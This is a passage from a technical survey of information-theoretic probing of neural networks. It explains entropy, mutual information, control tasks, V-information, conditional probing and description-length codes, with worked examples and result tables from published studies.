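# Information-theoretic probing of neural networks and the use of entropy trajectories

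## Entropy, mutual information and what a probe measures

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and turns those into an output. Information-theoretic probing is a family of methods for studying what information the activations carry and how the network forms its output from them. The methods use entropy, mutual information and code length, which come from the mathematical theory of communication. Some need labelled examples. A researcher picks a property, such as whether each word in a sentence is a noun or a verb, trains a small model (a probe) to predict it from the activations, and reports in bits how much the activations helped. These methods grew out of the older practice of training a classifier on the activations and reporting only its accuracy. Other methods need no labels and track an entropy from layer to layer, from word to word as the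 network generates text, or over the course of training. The resulting sequence of values is called an entropy trajectory.

### Four definitions

Entropy is the average surprise of a probability distribution. An outcome of probability p carries a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so an outcome with a chance of one half carries one bit and an outcome with a chance of one quarter carries two. For a variable T with possible values t,

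H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t).

With three outcomes of probability 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Three equally likely outcomes give about 1.58 bits, the maximum for three outcomes, and the entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats (1.5 bits is about 1.04 nats).

Cross-entropy is the average surprise when outcomes follow a distribution p but the forecaster's probabilities are q:

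H(p, q) = −Σ p(t) log₂ q(t).

A forecaster who assigns probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 to the three outcomes above has a cross-entropy of 1.75 bits, which is 0.25 bits more than the entropy. Cross-entropy is never less than the entropy. Training a classifier usually means adjusting it until its cross-entropy on the training labels stops falling.

Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another:

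I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T | R) is the entropy left in T, on average, for someone who knows R. In a probing experiment T is the label and R is the representation, meaning the activations that the network produces for one word or one image. Nobody knows the true probabilities behind real text, so researchers have to estimate H(T | R). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, do it with a trained probe. Sampling error aside, the probe's cross-entropy cannot fall below the true H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower limit on the mutual information.

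By the data-processing inequality, no function c of a representation can add information about a label:

I(T; c(R)) ≤ I(T; R).

Each layer of a network is a function of the layer before, so information about a label can only stay the same or shrink with depth. This makes it awkward to study networks by measuring mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues applied this argument to BERT, a network that encodes sentences. Under the mild assumption that no two sentences yield identical activations, they concluded that BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about a word's part of speech as the plain sentence does, so by this measure the network contributes nothing.

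Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers at successive points in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, to predict the category of the picture. The error rate was 0.99 on the input pixels, 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after the last. The information about the category cannot have increased with depth, but it became easier to extract with a linear map. The paper illustrates the difference with a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of an image file. A person in the savannah could use only the photograph. Mutual information does not measure how easily information can be extracted, and usable information is a later attempt to do so.

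### Layers, residual stream and output

Most of the experiments on language concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a table supplies a vector for each token. Every layer then updates the vector at every position in two moves, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write as two additions:

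x_mid = x_old + attention(x_old at this and earlier positions)

x_new = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The attention block moves information between positions by computing a weighted sum of transformed vectors from the current position and the ones before it. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. Both blocks only add to the vector at each position, so it acts as a running total, called the residual stream. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

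After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into a probability distribution, which is the model's prediction of the next token. The prediction comes from the last position, the only one that can attend to the whole text.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream persists unless a later layer removes it. A probe at layer 20 may therefore succeed because layer 3 added the information to the stream and nothing removed it, whether or not any later layer depends on it.

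The data-processing inequality means that information about a label cannot increase from one layer to the next when all positions are taken together. It can increase at a single position, which is where most probes are applied, because attention brings in information from other positions. In "greed can blind love", the vector that enters the first layer for "love" does not show that the word is the object of the verb. A few layers later, attention may have mixed in enough of "greed can blind" to determine this.

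### Linear probes and the trouble with accuracy

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the trained network over a set of labelled examples and stores the activations h from one layer. The probe is the function softmax(Wh + b). Training adjusts W and b to lower the cross-entropy on the labels, while the network's own weights stay frozen. For tagging English words with one of 45 parts of speech, W has 45 rows, one per tag. The fitting problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio note, so it has no poor local minima. The researcher then reports the probe's accuracy on held-out examples.

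The meaning of a probe's accuracy is much less settled than the method for measuring it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, found that researchers took high accuracy as a sign of a representation's quality, or of the readability or extractability of the information in it, often without defining these terms. Many took low accuracy to mean that the property was absent. Some also took a linear probe's success as evidence that the network itself uses the property. This does not follow, because the probe is trained separately from the network, and a correlation between activations and labels does not show that the network's output depends on the property. Belinkov also asks how to tell whether a given score, such as 87.8, is high.

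How to interpret a probe's accuracy depends on what the probe would score on a worthless representation. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained probes on LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence one word at a time, including one with random, untrained weights. Probes on the untrained LSTM came within 3 percentage points of the best trained model on part-of-speech tags and within 8 on a much finer set of 1,327 grammatical tags.

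When they cut the probe's training data to 1%, the untrained network scored below every trained one, and below the baseline of giving each word its most frequent tag. They proposed that an untrained network scrambles its input but loses little of it, so a probe with plenty of data can recover the neighbouring words and memorise which tags go with which configurations. They tested this by training probes to identify a neighbouring word, and the probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one.

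This also happens in networks other than LSTMs. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio saw the probe error drop from 8% to 2% across untrained layers. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compared ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs, with a copy whose weights above the word embeddings were random. Part-of-speech accuracy at the first layer was 97.8% for the real model and 95.7% for the random copy. The gap was wider for semantic roles (who did what to whom), at 91.9% against 84.4%. Accuracy can therefore help distinguish a trained model from a random one, but on easy tasks it barely does.

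### Control tasks

The other problem is that the probe can memorise labels. The classic treatment is Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which tests the probe on a control task that no representation could encode. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, in proportion to how common the tags are, and assigned it to every occurrence of the word. If "dog" draws the tag for a past-tense verb, every "dog" is labelled a past-tense verb. A probe can learn such labels only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

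They built a second control for a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. For this control, they randomly assigned each vocabulary item one of three rules, which attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with small neural networks with a hidden layer of 1,000 units. For dependencies, the linear probe was bilinear because that task relates two vectors. The representations came from the first layer of ELMo, and the labels came from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus with 39,832 training sentences.

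| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, hidden layer of 1,000 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, hidden layer of 10 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependencies, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies, hidden layer of 1,000 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the larger probe is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on real tags and more than twenty points more accurate on random ones. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers its accuracy on real tags, so most of its capacity was unused or only helped it memorise. Dropout, the usual remedy for an oversized probe, did not reliably help. Even the linear probe memorises enough to reach 71.2% on random tags. The case for simple probes is weaker on dependencies, where the hidden layer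 adds 3.3 points of accuracy on the real task. A bilinear probe may be unable to extract some of what ELMo encodes about sentence structure.

Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that probes rely on word identity, which is a strong clue to part of speech when combined with other indicators. An untrained network run on the same word embeddings reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6. Although selectivity is meant to expose uninformative results, this was only 5.4 points below the first trained layer.

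Control tasks work for properties of single words, but Belinkov says it is unclear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. Researchers must also search manually for a probe with high accuracy on the real task and low accuracy on the control task. Voita and Titov show that accuracy can mislead without that search. At ELMo's embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. The random tags depend only on word identity, which is all that an embedding holds, while real tags sometimes need context. A reader who saw only the accuracies would conclude that ELMo had learned the random tags better than the real ones.

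### What has an entropy, and along which axis

So far, "entropy" has meant the entropy of a label given a representation, H(T | R). Estimating it requires labels and a probe, and it cannot exceed the entropy of the labels, which is at most 5.5 bits for 45 tags. Papers in this field also report the entropy of two quite different objects, sometimes calling it just "entropy".

Matrix-based entropy is a kind of entropy computed from the activations alone, without labels. It is calculated by comparing the activations for every pair of inputs in a batch and measuring how evenly the eigenvalues of the resulting similarity matrix are spread. The value is low when the activations lie along a few directions and can reach 12 bits when they have 4,096 dimensions.

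One pass of the model over one text is enough to compute the entropy of its predicted next-token distribution directly, without labels or a batch. This entropy is at most 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000. The logit lens extends the measurement to intermediate layers by applying the output layer to their hidden states.

A low value on one of these objects implies nothing by itself about another. Suppose that a batch holds equally many nouns and verbs, and that every activation is either some fixed vector v or its negative. All the activations lie along one line, so their matrix-based entropy is zero. If v always goes with nouns and −v with verbs, the entropy of the label given the representation is also zero. If the signs are random, that conditional entropy is one bit, its maximum, while the matrix-based entropy is still zero. The predicted distribution can also change while the other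 two quantities stay fixed. Doubling every number in the output matrix makes any non-uniform prediction more confident but leaves the activations, and whatever a probe could find in them, unchanged.

An entropy trajectory also needs an axis, such as layers or tokens. Over layers, the text and the weights stay fixed and only depth varies. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) tracks entropy through a language model this way. Over tokens, the text grows. A language model computes the probability of a passage as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so each generated token has its own predicted distribution and entropy. Since the model samples each token from such a distribution, a second run on the same question may produce a different trajectory.

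A trajectory over reasoning steps is coarser than one over tokens. A step is a stretch of generated text, such as one line of a worked solution, and the researcher has to decide where it ends and whether its entropy is the average over its tokens, the maximum or the last value. For the same text, the trajectory can rise under one choice and fall under another. In a trajectory over training, the inputs can stay the same while the weights change, so each point effectively belongs to a different network.

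## Measuring a probe's result in bits instead of accuracy

A probe gives every label a probability, but accuracy counts only how often the most probable label is right, whether the probe gave it 51% or 99%. Cross-entropy takes the probabilities into account. Training a probe already means lowering its cross-entropy, so researchers can report a result in bits without running a new experiment. Pimentel and colleagues use that cross-entropy to calculate a lower bound on mutual information, and they concluded that the usual preference for simple probes is a mistake.

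### From cross-entropy to mutual information

Let p(t | r) be the true probability of label t given representation r, which nobody knows, and let q(t | r) be the probability that the probe assigns. The probe's cross-entropy, H_q(T | R), is the average of log₂ 1/q(t | r) over fresh examples. Multiplying and dividing by p inside the logarithm splits it into two averages, with E standing for the average over examples:

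H_q(T | R) = E[log₂ 1/p(t | r)] + E[log₂ p(t | r)/q(t | r)]

The first average is H(T | R), the entropy left in the label for someone who knows the representation. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra surprise of forecasting with q when the truth is p. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(T | R). Subtracting both from the label's entropy gives the bound:

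I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Suppose a label has two equally common values, so that H(T) is 1 bit, and two probes each predict it correctly on 90% of held-out examples. The first probe always assigns a probability of 0.9 to the value it predicts. Its cross-entropy is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits, so the estimate of mutual information is 0.53 bits. The second always assigns 0.6, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.80 bits and an estimate of 0.20 bits. Both probes have the same accuracy and take the same representation as input, so the 0.33-bit gap is due to the probes. If the second probe is linear, multiplying its weights by about 5.4 turns it into the first without changing any of its predictions.

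Overconfidence raises a probe's cross-entropy more than caution does. With two labels, a probe that is right 90% of the time but always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.9999 has a cross-entropy of 1.33 bits. Subtracting this from a label entropy of 1 bit gives a mutual information estimate of −0.33 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. A result in bits therefore depends on how well the probe's probabilities match its error rate, while accuracy does not.

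### The argument for the strongest probe

Sampling error aside, every probe gives a valid lower limit on the information an activation contains about the labels, so the highest limit is the closest to the true value. A researcher should therefore report the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data, however large it is. This departs from the practice of Alain and Bengio and of Hewitt and Liang, who preferred linear or small probes so that the probe could not "learn the task" by itself. Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between learning the task and extracting information from the activation. The activation is the probe's only information about the sentence, so if the probe predicts the labels of new sentences, the activation must have reduced the uncertainty about those labels, however much computation the probe needed.

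They also object to control tasks, which penalise a probe for predicting random labels well. The best solution to such a task is a lookup table with no trained parameters. It returns the label each word had in training and guesses the most frequent label for new words. Control tasks therefore favour probes that are bad at memorising words, even though memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

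Hewitt and Liang noticed that their larger probe often mistook words ending in -s for plural proper nouns, and suggested that it reflected what ELMo encodes less faithfully than their simpler probe. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the larger probe was still more accurate overall, so the simpler one would mislead more often.

The paper's argument is hard to fault if the aim is to estimate mutual information, but the paper also gives the best reason to doubt that aim.

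### Why a perfect probe would be useless

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), whose work *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes, split a probe's cross-entropy into three parts:

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + probe error

The probe error is the KL divergence from the derivation above. The label entropy H(T) is the same for every layer. If I(T; R) is also the same for every layer, then any difference in cross-entropy between layers is a difference in probe error.

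The data-processing inequality implies exactly this if no two sentences produce identical activations, because BERT then has an inverse. For a sentence S,

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S).

The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal too. A perfect probe would give the same number of bits for the whole sentence's activations at any layer as for the raw text.

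Pimentel and colleagues supported their assumption that activations are unique by noting that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues have since proved a version of this assumption for transformers that process text from left to right, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). If the initial weights are random and the activation functions are smooth, then with probability one, two different prompts have different final states at the last position, and this remains true after training with gradient descent.

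They also compared the last-position states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two identical at any layer of any model they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. Their algorithm reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error from the states at one layer of GPT-2 Small.

The proof also covers untrained networks. Mutual information therefore cannot distinguish a trained language model from one with random weights, because the last state of either identifies the whole prompt. It also does not depend on whether the states of two prompts lie 0.001 apart or 9 apart, although that distance may greatly affect what a probe can learn from only a few thousand examples.

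### Control functions and eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues looked at a difference between two mutual informations instead. A control function c removes something from the representation. Theirs identifies the word behind an activation and replaces the activation with a fixed vector for that word, which discards the context. The gain is the information that this loses:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

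The estimated gain is the cross-entropy of a probe on the fixed vectors minus that of a probe on BERT's activations. The true gain cannot be negative, because the fixed vectors, c(R), are a function of the activations, R.

They measured it for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, on part-of-speech tagging and on dependency labelling, which means naming the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on. For each estimate they trained 50 neural networks with randomly chosen settings, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data and reported its cross-entropy on test data. The fixed vectors came from fastText, which has a separate model for each language and gives each word one vector. All entropies and gains in the table are in bits.

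| Language | Training words (tagging) | Tag entropy | Left given BERT | Left given fastText | Gain, tags | Gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
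| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

On part-of-speech tagging, BERT beats fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and never by more than 9% of the tag entropy. A word's identity usually determines its part of speech, so context adds little. Dependency labels need more context, and BERT beats fastText on them in every language. The gain is largest in English, at 12% of the label entropy, and is below 5% in five languages.

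The negative gains cannot be true values. They mean that the best of 50 probes on BERT's Turkish activations was further from the true probabilities than the best of 50 on fastText vectors. The same problem appears in a control by Pimentel and colleagues, which gives the probe only the word's identity and lets it learn its own vector for each word. By the data-processing inequality, word identity is at least as informative as any vector looked up from it. But the control left more entropy than fastText in every language, with 0.64 bits against 0.39 for English tags and 0.88 against 0.23 for Turkish ones.

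So even strong probes did not estimate mutual information closely enough to rank these quantities correctly. The estimates reflect how easily a probe could learn the task from the available examples. Closer estimates would not have helped much with understanding BERT, either. With perfect probes, as the paper notes, the gain becomes I(T; S | W), the information that a sentence S carries about a word's label T beyond what the word W provides. This is a property of the language (Turkish or English, for example) rather than of BERT. The paper concludes that researchers should define ease of extraction formally, but leaves that to others.

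### Information relative to a family of probes

A definition of this sort had just appeared. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with a set V of functions that an observer can use, called a predictive family. Each function takes a representation and returns a probability distribution over labels. The V-entropy H_V(T | R) is the lowest average surprise that any function in V can reach, and H_V(T) is the lowest without access to the representation. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

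I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

The only condition on the family is that, for any distribution one of its functions can output, it must also contain a function that outputs that distribution for every input. Linear probes meet this condition because setting their weights to zero leaves only the constant term. The condition guarantees that V-information is never negative, since an observer can always ignore a useless representation.

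For a linear probe, H_V(T) equals H(T), so the V-information is the label's entropy minus the cross-entropy of the best linear probe. Pimentel and colleagues use the same subtraction, but they treat the result for a linear probe as a possibly loose lower bound on mutual information, while for Xu and colleagues it is the quantity of interest, apart from errors in training and sampling. If both probes in the 90% accuracy example are linear, the linear V-information is at least 0.53 bits, and the cautious probe is a poorly fitted member of the linear family.

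V-information can increase through processing. Suppose that a representation holds two independent random bits and that the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. No linear probe can do better than assigning 0.5 to each label, so the linear V-information is zero. If the next layer computes this label and stores it in one coordinate, the linear V-information becomes one bit. The mutual information with the label is one bit at both layers. Xu and colleagues make the same point with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same mutual information with the topic of the message, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text.

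If the probe family V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. The argument over simple and strong probes is then about which V to choose. When H_V(T) = H(T), V-information is lower than mutual information by exactly the error of the best probe in V. One side of the argument treats this difference as the probe's error, and the other treats it as a finding.

Choosing a small family also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from N examples is, with high probability, within a certain margin of the true V-information. This margin grows with the complexity of V and shrinks as N grows. Mutual information in high dimensions has no comparably practical guarantee. But with 100,000 examples, log-probabilities between −10 and 10 and a confidence of 98%, the part of the margin that does not depend on V is already about 0.28 bits, more than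 most of the tagging gains in the table. This is a worst-case figure, and the actual error is usually smaller.

### Measuring what a layer adds to a baseline

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) adopt V-information in reply to Pimentel and colleagues. They point out that a function that gives every sentence its own integer preserves as much mutual information as BERT does, but nobody would call the integers a good representation. They accept the data-processing argument and conclude from it that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing.

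Their own contribution concerns baselines. The usual comparison trains one probe on a layer and another on a baseline, such as the network's input embeddings, and subtracts the second probe's result from the first's. This can miss information when the layer and the baseline hold different parts of the answer. Suppose a label consists of two independent random bits, and the baseline holds only the first while the layer holds only the second. Each probe extracts one bit, so the difference is zero and the layer appears to add nothing.

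Conditional probing also trains two probes, but the first receives the baseline and the layer joined together, and the second receives the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. In the example, the first extracts two bits and the second extracts one. The difference is one bit, which is what the layer contributes. Formally, for a baseline B and a layer R,

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R).

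If the baseline is a function of the layer, the layer already contains all the baseline's information. Subtracting the baseline's mutual information from the layer's then gives the same result as conditioning on the baseline, which is why Pimentel and colleagues could compute a conditional quantity by subtraction. This no longer holds when probes are restricted to a particular family, because a later layer may still determine which word it came from while making that word much harder for a linear probe to identify.

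The experiments test Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that linear probes do better on ELMo's first layer than on its second because word identity is easier to extract there. Hewitt and colleagues trained linear probes on English text for five properties, with ELMo's embedding layer as the baseline. Their results, in bits of V-information, are:

| Property | Layer 1, subtraction | Layer 2, subtraction | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
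|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

When the probe also receives the word embedding, the first layer's lead falls from 0.04 bits to 0.02 on coarse tags and from 0.18 to 0.13 on dependency labels. Hewitt and Liang's suspicion was therefore partly right, though the first layer still gives the probe more information about syntax.

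The sentiment row gives an idea of the error in these figures. In theory, the conditional value can never be lower than the subtraction, because a probe that receives both inputs can ignore the baseline. But at the first layer the conditional value is 0.17 bits and the subtraction is 0.18, so differences of 0.01 bits in this table deserve little weight.

The effect was clearer in RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers above its embeddings. Measured by subtraction, part-of-speech information declined in the later layers. The conditional measure showed that only the information already available in the embeddings declined, while the information that depends on context remained usable deep into the network. Conditioning narrowed the differences between layers for dependency labels but did not change the results for named entities or sentiment.

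### What bits add to accuracy

Measuring in bits lets us compare a probe's result with the entropy of the labels. The English tags in Pimentel and colleagues' data have an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so it accounted for 94% of the total. An accuracy of 94% doesn't show how much uncertainty a probe removed, since a probe can reach it by always guessing the same label if that label is common enough. We can subtract a baseline from an accuracy too, but the difference in bits estimates a defined quantity, the information that the layer adds for a given family of probes.

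Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V, the family of allowed probes, as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property. Choosing a linear family, for example, means hypothesizing that a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates is enough to read the property.

The result still depends on the probe family. In the example where the label says whether two bits differ, a linear probe finds zero bits and a small neural network finds one, and neither is wrong. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately make no claim about which family is correct. Some of the studies they cite argue for simple families, some argue for complex ones, and others report results for several levels of complexity. A figure such as 0.2 bits therefore has to be reported with its family, and figures from different families are not comparable. V-information also leaves out the number of examples a probe needs, which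 description-length methods take into account.

### Recent uses on large language models

Researchers who study large language models have adopted baseline comparisons more readily than measurement in bits. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) applied conditional probing to Qwen3-32B acting as a customer-service agent. The agent makes a series of calls to external tools, and the probe predicts whether the output of one call supplies an argument for a later one. Sun and Kazakov measured the probe's success by AUROC rather than bits. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random linked pair of calls above a random unlinked pair.

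A baseline given only the positions of the calls reached 0.792, and adding the residual stream raised this to 0.869. With a stronger baseline that was also given the names of the tools, the gain shrank from 0.078 to 0.041. A neural-network probe reached 0.866, no better than the linear one, so the choice of probe family made little difference here.

The control with random weights is harder to interpret. Adding activations from an untrained copy of the model lowered the AUROC to 0.738, below the positional baseline. An ideal probe would have ignored these activations, but the actual probe could not because it had 10,240 inputs and only 1,129 pairs. The reported advantage of 0.131 for the trained model over the untrained one therefore partly measures how much useless inputs lowered the probe's score.

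*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses V-information to measure how much each layer of Llama, Mistral and Gemma models contributes to producing the answer stated in a supplied passage. In the Llama models, the middle layers generally scored higher than the last layer.

Yuan and colleagues trained no probe, however. Their only function was the logit lens, so their measure amounts to the average log-probability that the lens gives the correct answer. Xu and colleagues require the family of functions to include some that ignore the input. A family containing only the logit lens does not meet this condition, so the measure is no longer guaranteed to be non-negative. Amplifying one layer fivefold raised Llama2-7B's score from 54.3% to 75.0% on questions about counterfactual passages, but Yuan and colleagues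 chose that layer by its accuracy on validation questions, so the improvement is not evidence for the measure.

Some researchers still defend probes with the older argument that they are small. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen2.5-7B for the answers to reasoning problems before it had generated any text. Their method, V-probing, combines a linear classifier with a small trainable change to the input embeddings, and is unrelated to V-information. They argue that the probe has too few parameters to solve the problems itself, and report that it does little better than guessing on a randomly initialised model.

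That holds for most of their tasks. On true-or-false mathematics questions, where guessing gives 50%, the probe scored 53.7% on the random model and 64.9% on the pretrained one. On multiple-choice deduction puzzles, where guessing gives 25%, it scored between 35% and 57% on the random model and at least 89% on the pretrained one. The pretrained model clearly helped a great deal on the puzzles, but the probe was large enough to do better than guessing without it.

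Even a conditional gain can mislead when the data change, because the gain available may change too. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies and probed them for a quantity needed to weight the studies. The scores are values of R², the share of variance explained, which Xu and colleagues show is V-information for a linear family, up to scale. On noisier data, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the most that a linear predictor could gain from the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The transformer's share of the available gain stayed at 0.95, so the lower score did not show that the representation had degraded.

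Garg also computed baselines for published probes of language models, using only the text that the models received. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) had probed Llama-2 for the coordinates of named places. For places around the world, a baseline using counts of short letter sequences in the names reached an R² of 0.61, and the published probes explained 63–77% of the remaining variance. For places in New York City, the text baseline reached 0.33 and the published probes reached 0.22 and 0.36, so the probes showed little information beyond what borough names and numbers in the text provide.

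Chen and colleagues (2024) used probes on Llama-2-Chat to predict users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with accuracies of 0.94–0.98. A classifier given only the words of the conversations scored 0.92–0.98. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal these attributes, so we can't tell from the probes' accuracies whether the model represents its users.

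## Measuring how easily a label can be read from a representation

Two layers can have the same V-information even if training a good probe takes a hundred labelled examples at one and a hundred thousand at the other. Voita and Titov proposed description-length probing, another way to define ease of extraction, which also accounts for the number of examples needed. It measures how many bits it takes to send a set of labels to someone who already has the representations, including the extra bits needed because the probe must be learned.

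### Sending labels from Alice to Bob

Alice has n representations, r₁ to rₙ, and their labels, t₁ to tₙ. Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they both had the same trained probe q, Alice could use a code in which a label with probability q costs log₂(1/q) bits. The whole message would then cost

L = Σ log₂ 1/q(tᵢ | rᵢ),

which is the probe's cross-entropy, summed over the items instead of averaged. Nobody actually sends anything, since the researcher only needs the length. For comparison, Alice could ignore the representations and treat all K possible labels as equally likely, which costs n log₂ K bits. This is the uniform code.

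But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, and Alice trained it on the labels he is missing. A large probe could memorise them all and bring the sum close to zero. The message must therefore also include what Bob needs to obtain the probe, and Voita and Titov use two codes that do this.

### The online code

In the online code, also called the prequential code, Alice never sends the probe. She and Bob agree in advance on its architecture, its random seed, the training algorithm and a division of the data into blocks. They then proceed as follows:

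1. Alice sends the labels of the first block with the uniform code.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on the labels that Bob now has. They start from the same seed and use the same data, so they get the same probe.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block, which costs the probe's summed cross-entropy on that block.
4. They train again on everything sent so far, and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

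If the blocks end at items n₁ < n₂ < … < n_S = n, and q_k is the probe trained on the first n_k items, the length is

L_online = n₁ log₂ K + Σ_k Σ_i log₂ 1/q_k(tᵢ | rᵢ),

where k runs from 1 to S − 1 and i runs over the items in block k + 1. Every label is new to the probe that encodes it, so memorising old labels helps only if it helps to predict new ones.

Suppose there are four possible labels and 1,000 items, and we want to compare representations A and B.

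| Items | Labels the probe has learned from | Cost with A (bits) | Cost with B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 100 × 2 = 200 | 100 × 2 = 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 100 × 1.2 = 120 | 100 × 1.8 = 180 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 200 × 0.8 = 160 | 200 × 1.4 = 280 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 600 × 0.5 = 300 | 600 × 0.5 = 300 |
| Total | | 780 | 960 |

The uniform code is 2,000 bits long, so A compresses the labels by a factor of 2.6 and B by a factor of 2.1. The two probes have the same loss on the last block, and a researcher looking only at final accuracy could conclude that A and B were equally good. B's code is 180 bits longer because the probe needs more examples to learn the labels from B than from A.

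Voita and Titov also split the total codelength into a part for the labels, which is the cross-entropy of a probe trained on all the data, and a part for the probe, which is the rest. If that final probe had a loss of 0.4 bits per item on both representations, the labels would account for 400 bits of each total, and the probe would account for the remaining 380 bits with A and 560 with B.

### The variational code

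In the variational code, Alice does send the probe. Sending every weight at a fixed precision would be simplest, but very wasteful. A probe with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units has about two million weights, so even one bit per weight would take about 2,000 kilobits.

The variational code instead gives each weight a probability distribution. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α for the weights θ, and training finds a distribution β that minimises

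L_var = KL(β ‖ α) + E[Σ log₂ 1/q_θ(tᵢ | rᵢ)],

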